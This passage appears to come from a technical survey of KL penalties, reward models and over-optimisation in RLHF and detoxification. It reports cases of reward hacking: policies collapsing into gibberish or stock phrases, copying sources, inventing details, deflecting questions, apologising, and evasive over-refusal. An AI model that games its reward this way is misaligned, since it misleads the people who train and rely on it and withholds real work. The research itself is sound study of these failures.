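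A stronger penalty doesn't always help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the text's real value and $X$ is the scorer's error. The result depends on how often the reference model's texts receive extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, or formally if

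$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

If such errors make the reward heavy-tailed but the real value is not heavy-tailed, some policies can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Their texts are on average no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

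The policy achieves this by exploiting the scorer very rarely. Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, which is heavy-tailed. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces an error above a million in one of every 100,000 texts and keeps the rest ordinary, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

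With a light tail this saving disappears. If the probability of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, both strategies require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the real value, and the real value has no upper limit, then the real value of the best policy's texts grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for random tokens and for text from a chat model mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse errors elsewhere.

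A toxicity score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, so this failure does not apply to Perspective's scores. Log odds have no such limit in principle. But a bounded reward can still give bad results, as the gibberish in the three-reply example shows with a moderate error. The reassuring theorem also assumes that errors are independent of real value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They use this to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

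### Stopping early

A developer can also limit how far a policy moves by ending training sooner. In an idealised case, this has the same effect as a penalty. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every text by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales the total to 1. After $k$ steps without any penalty, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\eta\, r(y)},$$

which is the best penalised policy for $\beta = 1/(k\eta)$. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the table for the three replies becomes a record of training. The civil reply reaches 76.9% after 10 steps and 99.9% after 100, and by step 1,000 the policy writes gibberish 78.6% of the time. Real updates to a neural network are noisier and less even, so the match is only approximate.

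The main argument for early stopping is that a developer can use evidence to decide when to stop. Developers have to choose a fixed $\beta$ before they know where the classifier fails, though OpenAI's controller could adjust $\beta$ to reach a chosen divergence. A developer who saves versions of the policy during training can have people rate samples from each and keep the best version.

Stopping early may also help with heavy-tailed errors. The theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training still has to find them. Policy-gradient training learns only from sampled texts, and a run of 2 million samples would almost certainly not include a text with a probability of one in $10^{18}$. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they did not test early stopping.

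Early stopping requires someone to measure quality independently of the reward. In the three-reply example, the average reward is still rising when the policy turns to gibberish, so stopping when the reward levels off would be too late. A KL penalty works without this monitoring. The two methods can also be combined. According to Khalifa and colleagues, PPLM used a KL penalty with early stopping and other safeguards because the penalty alone did not prevent degenerate text.

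### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

Since 2025, some researchers have left out the KL penalty when a program can check the model's answer, as in mathematics and coding. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that drop it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *ReLaX* (2025) states its objective as the expected reward alone, and argues that an automatic check of correctness avoids the reward hacking seen with learned preferences. Others keep the penalty, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its formula for GRPO.

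The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when the check is reliable. If nonsense cannot pass, optimisation is less likely to push the policy towards text that the scorer can't judge reliably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires only that a check be accurate enough for optimisation to improve the real task, but warns that simple answer matching is brittle. A correct answer can fail because it is in an unexpected format.

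Even a perfect check gives the same reward to a policy that can produce one correct solution as to one that can produce many. Dymetman reviews evidence that trained models answer more questions correctly on the first attempt but fewer when they get many attempts, sometimes fewer than the model they started from. Suppose a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and a second in a fifth of them. On average, it solves 35% of the problems with one attempt at each and over 99% with 20. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, both figures become 50%.

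A weak penalty may not prevent this loss, as the collapse in Dymetman's three-token example suggests. He favours objectives that reward a policy for covering all the filtered model's answers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) takes a related approach, training a model to respond as if it had received positive feedback. With right-or-wrong feedback, the target distribution contains only correct answers, so it solves the unpenalised problem without having to concentrate on a single answer.

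These results don't justify dropping the KL penalty in detoxification. A toxicity classifier can at best verify that a text contains no abuse, and a string of repeated word fragments passes because it contains none. Such a string would not match the answer key in a mathematics task, but in Faal and colleagues' experiment only the KL penalty discouraged the policy from producing it.

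## Fixed classifiers compared with reward models learned from human comparisons

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting model but does not fix flaws in the reward. RLHF instead uses a different reward, a model trained on people's choices between model-written texts. This reward model avoids several weaknesses of an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, but policies have also exploited learned rewards, sometimes in ways that closely resemble the failures in the detoxification experiments.

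### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers four continuations at a time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI later had labellers pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Their models wrote summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. As before, the reward model outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$.

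With two options, the softmax from the four-option task reduces to

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over all comparisons.

If a reward model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4, the gap of 0.8 means that it predicts a 69% chance that a labeller will choose A. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller chooses A and 1.17 if the labeller chooses B. Training then raises the chosen summary's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.31 if A is chosen and 0.69 if B is chosen. The less likely choice therefore changes the scores about twice as much.

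The reward model's training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two summaries being compared. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished model's scores to make summaries written by people average 0. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring summary. Like the toxicity labels, the gap measures agreement among raters more directly than it measures quality. If 70% of labellers prefer summary A to summary B, the loss is smallest at a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, whether A is slightly better for an obvious reason or much better for a debatable one.

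A comparison also doesn't record whether either option is acceptable. When both are abusive, one is still marked as better. Toxicity labels can show that both are abusive, because raters judge one comment at a time.

Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy improved and the labellers got used to its output. Many scores also fell on a few values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Comparisons carry less information per label but avoid most of these problems.

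### Four differences from an off-the-shelf classifier

| | Off-the-shelf toxicity classifier | Reward model learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the raters | Is this comment toxic? | Which of these outputs is better? |
| Source of the rated text | Mostly people commenting online | Mostly language models, including the policy |
| Does the scorer read the prompt? | Often not | Yes |
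| Does it change as the policy changes? | No | Yes, if researchers collect new labels |

Labellers asked which output is better can consider everything they care about. Stiennon and colleagues told theirs to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post and was clear, accurate and short. A policy trained on a reward learned from such comparisons loses points for gibberish if the reward model detects it, unlike a policy trained on a toxicity classifier.

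Giving a classifier or reward model the prompt as well as the continuation matters most when the two are objectionable only in combination. Perspective misses insults of this kind when researchers score only the continuation. A reward model for summaries could hardly work without the post being summarized, because it couldn't detect invented facts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a scorer that predicts well on the texts it learned from may still fail on the texts that a trained policy writes. A classifier built for online comments scores unfamiliar text from the start of the policy's training. A reward model initially scores text similar to its training data, but that similarity fades as the policy changes, unless researchers label the policy's new output and retrain the reward model on it.

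In their longest experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected human comparisons while the policy was learning and retrained the reward model 19 times per run. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy with a fixed reward model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Retraining made no difference when the task was to continue stories happily. The researchers warn that results vary a lot between training runs and that they could not afford to repeat them.

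Live retraining also made the software fragile and let bad labels through before anyone could check them, so Stiennon and colleagues worked in batches. They added about 17,600 comparisons before training their final reward models. Roughly half of these compared two summaries from the same policy, which had already trained against the previous reward model, so labellers were judging the kind of text that model had rewarded.

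None of the four differences is inherent to using a classifier. Facebook trained a safety classifier on conversations in which people provoked its chatbots, and Google had people judge LaMDA's own replies in context. The detoxification experiments on GPT-2, however, mostly used existing classifiers.

### Human choices against a review classifier

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on one task. They trained one policy on 5,000 human choices of the happiest of four continuations, and another on the Amazon review classifier from their mock sentiment task. Both policies continued 1,024 excerpts from books, and three labellers compared the continuations of each excerpt. The majority preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts. The choice of excerpts adds a margin of error of only about 3 points, but a different training run could have changed the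 result by more.

The policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons beat the original model on 88% of excerpts and did about as well as one trained on 20,000.

The judges came from the same pool of Scale AI workers as the labellers who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can show that a policy satisfies these labellers without showing that they reward the right thing. If the workers shared a quirk, such as a liking for smiling characters, the policy would have learned it from their labels, and the judges would have preferred its output for that reason.

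The experiment also changed several things at once. The human labelers answered a different question from the product reviewers, about a different kind of text. The 77% shows that a scorer built for the task beat one borrowed from another task, but not that comparisons work better than ratings, because nobody trained a classifier on stories that people had rated one by one for happiness. A toxicity classifier suits detoxification better than a review classifier suits happy fiction, so the gap might be smaller for detoxification. No toxicity experiment up to 2023 made this kind of comparison.

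Stiennon and colleagues provide a second comparison, using ROUGE instead of the classifier. ROUGE is a fixed formula that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score under either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen using a reward model.

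ROUGE also stopped being a useful measure once the policy improved. It matched labellers' preferences on 57% of summary pairs written by a model trained without human feedback, but on only about 50% of pairs written by the trained policy, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model still matched their preferences on 62% of the latter pairs. The labellers were more reliable than those in the sentiment task. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

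### Summaries copied from the source

After training on 60,000 labels, Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarisation policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although no part of its design was built for copying. Labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they chose a program that printed the source's first three sentences over the policy for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

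The instructions help to explain this. The researchers told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model. They also suspect that some labellers looked mainly for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

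The reward model may have predicted its labellers' choices quite well here. The problem was what the labellers rewarded, and retraining on fresh labels from the same people can't correct that. The copying in fact came from the run that retrained its reward model 19 times. Likewise, more toxicity ratings from people who mistake African-American English for abuse would only repeat the error.

### Over-optimised summaries

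Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely, and their main policies wrote good summaries. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The team then deliberately over-optimized other policies by running PPO against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge each policy.

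Mild optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell while the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

The published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats, versus 14 and 18 for the two main policies. Where a person had written that he would like to learn gymnastics, this policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight samples contain the word "dumbass" and a misspelling of "thoughtwise", and most end by begging for help, though they still convey roughly what each post was about. A reward model learned from human comparisons therefore produced the same kind of collapse into stock phrases as the sentiment classifier did in 2019.

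Tests of the reward models found smaller faults that a policy could exploit. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only about two thirds of the time. When the team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice, the smaller reward model preferred the version with the question in about two thirds of cases. Saleh and colleagues had deliberately rewarded their chatbot for asking questions, but this model learned a similar preference from its data, perhaps because most of the posts came from forums about relationships and advice.

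### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated judge

Drawing such curves precisely would require far more human labels than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a model, much as the mock sentiment task had. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT as the "gold" model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

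They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ has a known KL divergence from the original policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

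Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a run of reinforcement learning would go like this:

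| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

The gold score peaks at 20 nats, and by 148 nats the policy is no better than before training. The proxy score keeps rising over most of this range.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then checked its prediction for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could train further before the gold score fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Making the policy five times as large raised its starting score but hardly changed where the score peaked.

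Random errors in the proxy can't explain the peak. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high proxy score then brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true quality per point of proxy score. If the two vary equally, half of every gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so true quality would go on rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and still apply the rule to answers that are far too long.

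Their result on the KL penalty fits the idealised calculation about early stopping. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping the run earlier would have. They caution that this may depend on their PPO settings.

Replacing the reward model during training should help more. If researchers divide a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d \ln k$. A fixed toxicity classifier corresponds to $k = 1$. In the invented example, one replacement halfway to 20 nats would raise the score from 1.79 to about 3.0. This assumes that each new reward model works as well in its stage as the original did in the first. Gao and colleagues did not test that assumption.

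The gold model is itself a reward model, not a person, and it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. One example question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n$ at 10, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With $n$ at 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with $n$ at 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which got 0.55, more than the correct answer. The experiment measures how a policy exploits the differences between two reward models, so it cannot detect errors that both models share. The same limitation applies when one toxicity classifier is used to check another.

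### Exploits of recent reward models

The same rise and fall has since appeared in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern when the reward came from grading rubrics. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

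Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used three families of models and two gold reward models to measure how much of a policy's apparent improvement was real. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not reflect a gain in true quality, as measured by the gold models, and the gold reward levelled off during training.

One study compared two equally accurate proxy reward models, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident, specific answers, and policies trained on it invented details about things that don't exist in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and its policies deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will fail. Facebook's chatbots had learned deflection from prepared replies, whereas these policies developed it without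 them.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy that apologises constantly would also receive very high rewards from a toxicity classifier.

### Harmlessness in InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow

By 2022, developers of general assistants wanted models that were useful as well as inoffensive. For InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to a broad range of instructions. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking served as a comparison. OpenAI trained one reward model on all these comparisons, so a single score had to reflect helpfulness, truthfulness and harm. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first in this data, which could teach the reward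 model to prefer a useful answer even when the request was harmful.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons about harm and helpfulness in separate conversations. For the harm comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful of two replies. The team trained on both kinds together, and trained new reward models on fresh feedback as the policy improved. A reply that refuses to engage will usually win a comparison about harm alone, so the team had to rely on the helpfulness data to discourage evasiveness. The specificity score in LaMDA had a similar role.

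The training of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), falls between using a toxicity classifier and using a reward model learned from human comparisons. According to *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), DeepMind broke good behaviour down into 23 rules, which forbid, for example, threats and claims to have feelings or religious beliefs. People tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule, and raters marked yes or no for whether it had kept the rule. A rule reward model learned to predict these answers, and its output became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Raters also chose between Sparrow's replies, which provided ordinary preference data.

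A yes-or-no judgement about whether a reply breaks a rule has a fixed meaning, as a toxicity label does, so two bad replies can both fail. Sparrow's raters labelled its own text and saw the surrounding dialogue, unlike the raters who labelled Perspective's training data. With separate rules, a developer can also see which kind of behaviour is going wrong, which is not possible with a single preference score.

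### What a fixed classifier does better

Using a fixed classifier takes much less work than training a reward model on human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of labelling, plus much of the researchers' own time to train and check the labellers. Korbak and colleagues needed no new labels because they used Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's labels. Jigsaw's labels comprise at least 18 million judgments, far more than any of these preference datasets, but later researchers could reuse them for free.

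A fixed classifier's scores are repeatable. Two laboratories with the same copy of Detoxify can compare their results exactly, which was never possible with Perspective because its versions kept changing. A reward model loses this advantage when it is retrained, since each new version scores on its own scale and rewards slightly different things.

A fixed classifier is also easier to inspect than a reward model learned from human comparisons. Jigsaw published a definition of toxicity, so anyone could give Perspective pairs of sentences and see where its scores departed from that definition. Researchers can test a reward model with similar pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but "better" has no agreed definition, so it is harder to know which faults to look for.

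Because a toxicity classifier is narrow, it is a poor choice for the whole reward but a useful check on a broader one. The over-optimised summariser's reward model was trained on thousands of human choices, but it evidently did not stop the policy from swearing in all eight published samples. Detoxify does not assess summaries, but it would probably have flagged every one of these.

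## Which ideas passed between detoxification and preference training

Reinforcement learning against toxicity was not a precursor of preference training, in the sense of an earlier method that later researchers built on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human comparisons in September 2019, the same month that Saleh and colleagues published what they believed was the first toxicity reward for open-ended conversation. The detoxification papers of 2022 took much of their method from preference research. The case is somewhat better for score tokens, which researchers used against toxicity in 2020 and used again in 2023 with scores from human ratings, but the tokens were older than either use.

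Researchers had also trained language models on automatic scores before 2019. Ziegler and colleagues list earlier rewards based on BLEU (a formula that compares a machine translation with a human one), ROUGE, rules of music theory, detectors for events in stories, and models of coherence learned from existing text. None of these measured toxicity. They credit the idea of learning a reward from human choices to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, and note that such work had mostly been done in simple simulated environments.

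### The KL penalty

The line of work behind OpenAI's penalty began with music and chemistry. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained recurrent networks to write melodies and text descriptions of molecules. For the melodies, a network first learned to predict the next note. The researchers kept a frozen copy of it and used reinforcement learning to teach another copy some rules of music theory. They maximised

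$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[r(\tau)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\tau$ is a melody, $r$ its reward, $q$ the model in training and $p$ the frozen copy. Multiplying by $c$ gives the penalised reward that OpenAI later used, with $c$ in the role of $\beta$.

Jaques and colleagues wanted the penalty because they did not trust their reward, a few rules of harmony that did not fully describe good music. Earlier researchers had also pretrained a model and then applied reinforcement learning, but they let the second stage overwrite the first, which makes sense if the reward describes the whole task. With the penalty, training on the rules corrected certain faults while the frozen network preserved the rest of what the model had learned from data. People rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's.

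*Sequence Tutor* credits KL control, a branch of control theory, and cites papers from 2007 and 2012. Its main change was to measure the policy's distance from a model trained on data, as RLHF does. One earlier method had measured the policy's distance from its own previous version, and another its distance from a uniform choice among all actions.

In 2019, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* applied the same objective to chatbots, with rewards based on users' reactions. A form of preference training therefore used the penalty before any of the toxicity experiments did. Natasha Jaques worked on both this paper and Saleh and colleagues' toxicity experiment, which used no penalty.

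Ziegler and colleagues write that they were following both of these papers. In their 2020 work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues credit the penalty to an earlier paper on dialogue and say their overall approach is most similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert also traces the penalty to Jaques's work, though he mislabels the paper on melodies and molecules as one about dialogue agents. He adds that the controller for $\beta$ had a forerunner in the original 2017 PPO paper, which included a version that doubled or halved the penalty's weight to keep the divergence near a target.

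Detoxification researchers adopted both the KL penalty and the controller that adjusts its weight, $\beta$, from preference training. Faal and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues for the controller, changing only the limit at which the error is clipped, from 0.2 to 0.1, so that $\beta$ could move by at most 1% per step. Their explanation of the penalty repeats Stiennon and colleagues' almost word for word, including the warning about outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". They also propose using a reward model built from human preferences in future work.

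Lu and colleagues credit the KL term in Quark to earlier work that tuned language models with PPO. They reproduce that work's KL-penalised reward, which has the same form as OpenAI's. In Quark, they moved the KL term from the reward to the loss, where it is directly differentiable, and they suggest that this may have made training easier.

Some parts of the detoxification methods came from outside preference training. Faal and colleagues' baseline, the reward of the policy's most likely continuation, resembles one they cite from image-captioning research. Peng and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 in 2020 without a KL penalty. The documented borrowing from preference training is limited to the later PPO-style methods.

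### Score tokens and human ratings

Influence was less one-sided for score tokens, an existing technique that was applied early to toxicity. Korbak and colleagues trace conditional training to papers from 2017 to 2019, including CTRL, and cite Gehman and colleagues, Facebook's chatbot study and Quark as uses of the idea to reduce toxicity. Lu and colleagues, who developed Quark, credit control codes and the Decision Transformer.

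SteerLM (Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) used the technique as an alternative to RLHF. It starts with replies that people have rated on several attributes, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. One model learns to predict these ratings and labels a larger set of conversations. A second model learns to write each reply given its ratings, so users can ask for a reply with, say, high helpfulness and no toxicity. Much as in Quark's rounds, the second model then writes new replies to a request for high quality, the first model rates them, and the second model trains on the results.

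SteerLM differs from the toxicity tokens of 2020 in that its ratings are of replies to a user rather than online comments, and toxicity is only one of several attributes rated. A model conditioned on "safe" alone can produce safe replies by changing the subject, as Facebook's chatbots did. Conditioning on helpfulness as well encourages it to answer.

SteerLM resembles Quark, but both teams could have drawn on CTRL and the Decision Transformer, so the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other. SteerLM also came from NVIDIA, which had published Prabhumoye and colleagues' toxicity labels earlier that year, but a shared employer is weak evidence of borrowing. ALT is a clearer case of a detoxification method moving into preference training. It applied Quark's procedure to dialogue and to the summarisation of Reddit posts, a task that OpenAI had made standard in preference research.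 Quark was best known for detoxification, although its designers had intended it for any reward from the start.

In his thesis, Korbak lists further uses of control tokens, including one from 2023 that marked whether people approved of a chatbot's reply. He also argues that RLHF with a KL penalty and conditional training look alike, despite their differences, because both can be read as Bayesian conditioning. Conditional training approximates the distribution of ordinary text given a good score. Korbak distinguishes this argument from the stronger hypothesis that models trained by RLHF actually behave like conditioned models. His argument explains the likeness after the fact, and would hold even if the inventors of the two methods had never read each other's work.

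Shared vocabulary can also make the fields seem closer than they were. Korbak and colleagues call Detoxify a reward model and its output a "human preference score", which is defensible because Detoxify is trained on people's ratings. But by that definition, every experiment with a toxicity classifier is preference training, and it no longer makes sense to ask which field came first.

Detoxification's clearest contribution may have been to measurement. In 2021, Askell and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier built for comment moderation, to test assistants in Anthropic's early alignment research. Korbak and colleagues later chose it as the training signal for their experiment because of that earlier use. Researchers also moved between the two subjects. Amelia Glaese worked on DeepMind's 2021 study of detoxification and its side effects, and a year later was a lead author on the Sparrow paper.

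### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt $x$. A reward model trained on comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$ becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\big)$. The policy thus acts as its own reward model, and training needs neither PPO nor fresh samples. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and gives each text a 50% chance of being preferred. With $\beta$ at 0.1, predicting the human choice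 with 90% confidence requires the odds of the preferred text against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. DPO keeps both the frozen model and the coefficient $\beta$, so it continues the line of work that began with *Sequence Tutor*. Toxicity classifiers had no obvious influence on DPO, though Li and colleagues later used it for detoxification.

### The return of automatic graders

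Once developers had preference-trained assistants, some of them put automatic judgments back into the reward. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues did so in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wrote short statements that a grader could find true or false of a reply, such as that it refuses the request or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

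$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ is a reward model trained on comparisons about helpfulness. The team fitted the weights $w_i$ to example replies ranked by how well they followed the rules, whereas Saleh and colleagues and Jaques's dialogue team had set their weights by hand.

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. In this invented example, refusing has a weight of +2 and judging the user has a weight of −1.

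| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Rule terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies politely | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Refuses politely | 0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| Refuses with a lecture | 0.7 | +2 − 1 | 1.7 |

Of the three replies, the polite refusal earns the highest reward. A toxicity classifier of 2020 would probably have flagged none of them, because none contains abuse. The right behaviour also depends on the request. The rules penalise refusing a harmless question, so the policy can't earn a high reward by declining everything. They were partly meant to prevent overcautious or judgmental refusals, which resemble the evasive replies from Facebook's chatbots with baked-in safety. Developers can also change a rule by editing the grader's instructions, without collecting new ratings.

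Written grading criteria, or rubrics, extend the approach beyond safety. A rubric for a medical question might require an answer to name a likely cause, mention a dangerous alternative and say when to see a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the policy's reward depends on how many items the answer meets. A rubric is much more specific than a toxicity score, and a string of word fragments would fail every item. But the grader is still a model, and training can exploit its errors, as the over-optimisation in *Rubric Dropout* showed.

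Verifiable rewards replace a reward model's score with a program's check, so they measure something much closer to what developers want. Lambert considers them far less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and says this is why the KL penalty now plays a smaller part. The developers of GLM-5, a 2026 language model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipe for Kimi K3 has no reference model.

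Lambert offers another reason why training without a penalty can work. Because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, it tends to find a policy close to the starting model among those that solve a new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2026. This doesn't protect against a bad reward, however. OpenAI's sentiment policy also learned from its own samples, and without a penalty it ended up repeating one meaningless sentence.

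Training can still collapse with verifiable rewards. In June 2026, Ivison, Lambert and others published TMax, a recipe for training agents that work through a computer's command line. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out. Training was stable when the agent took fewer than five turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten.

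The cause seems to differ from that of the 2019 collapse. Lambert attributes the trouble mainly to differences between the policy being trained and the policy that produced its samples. The weights can change before a long task finishes, and the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. A penalty for moving away from the original model addresses this only indirectly. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 instead skips the update for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. This is a stricter version of the limit that PPO has always placed on each step.
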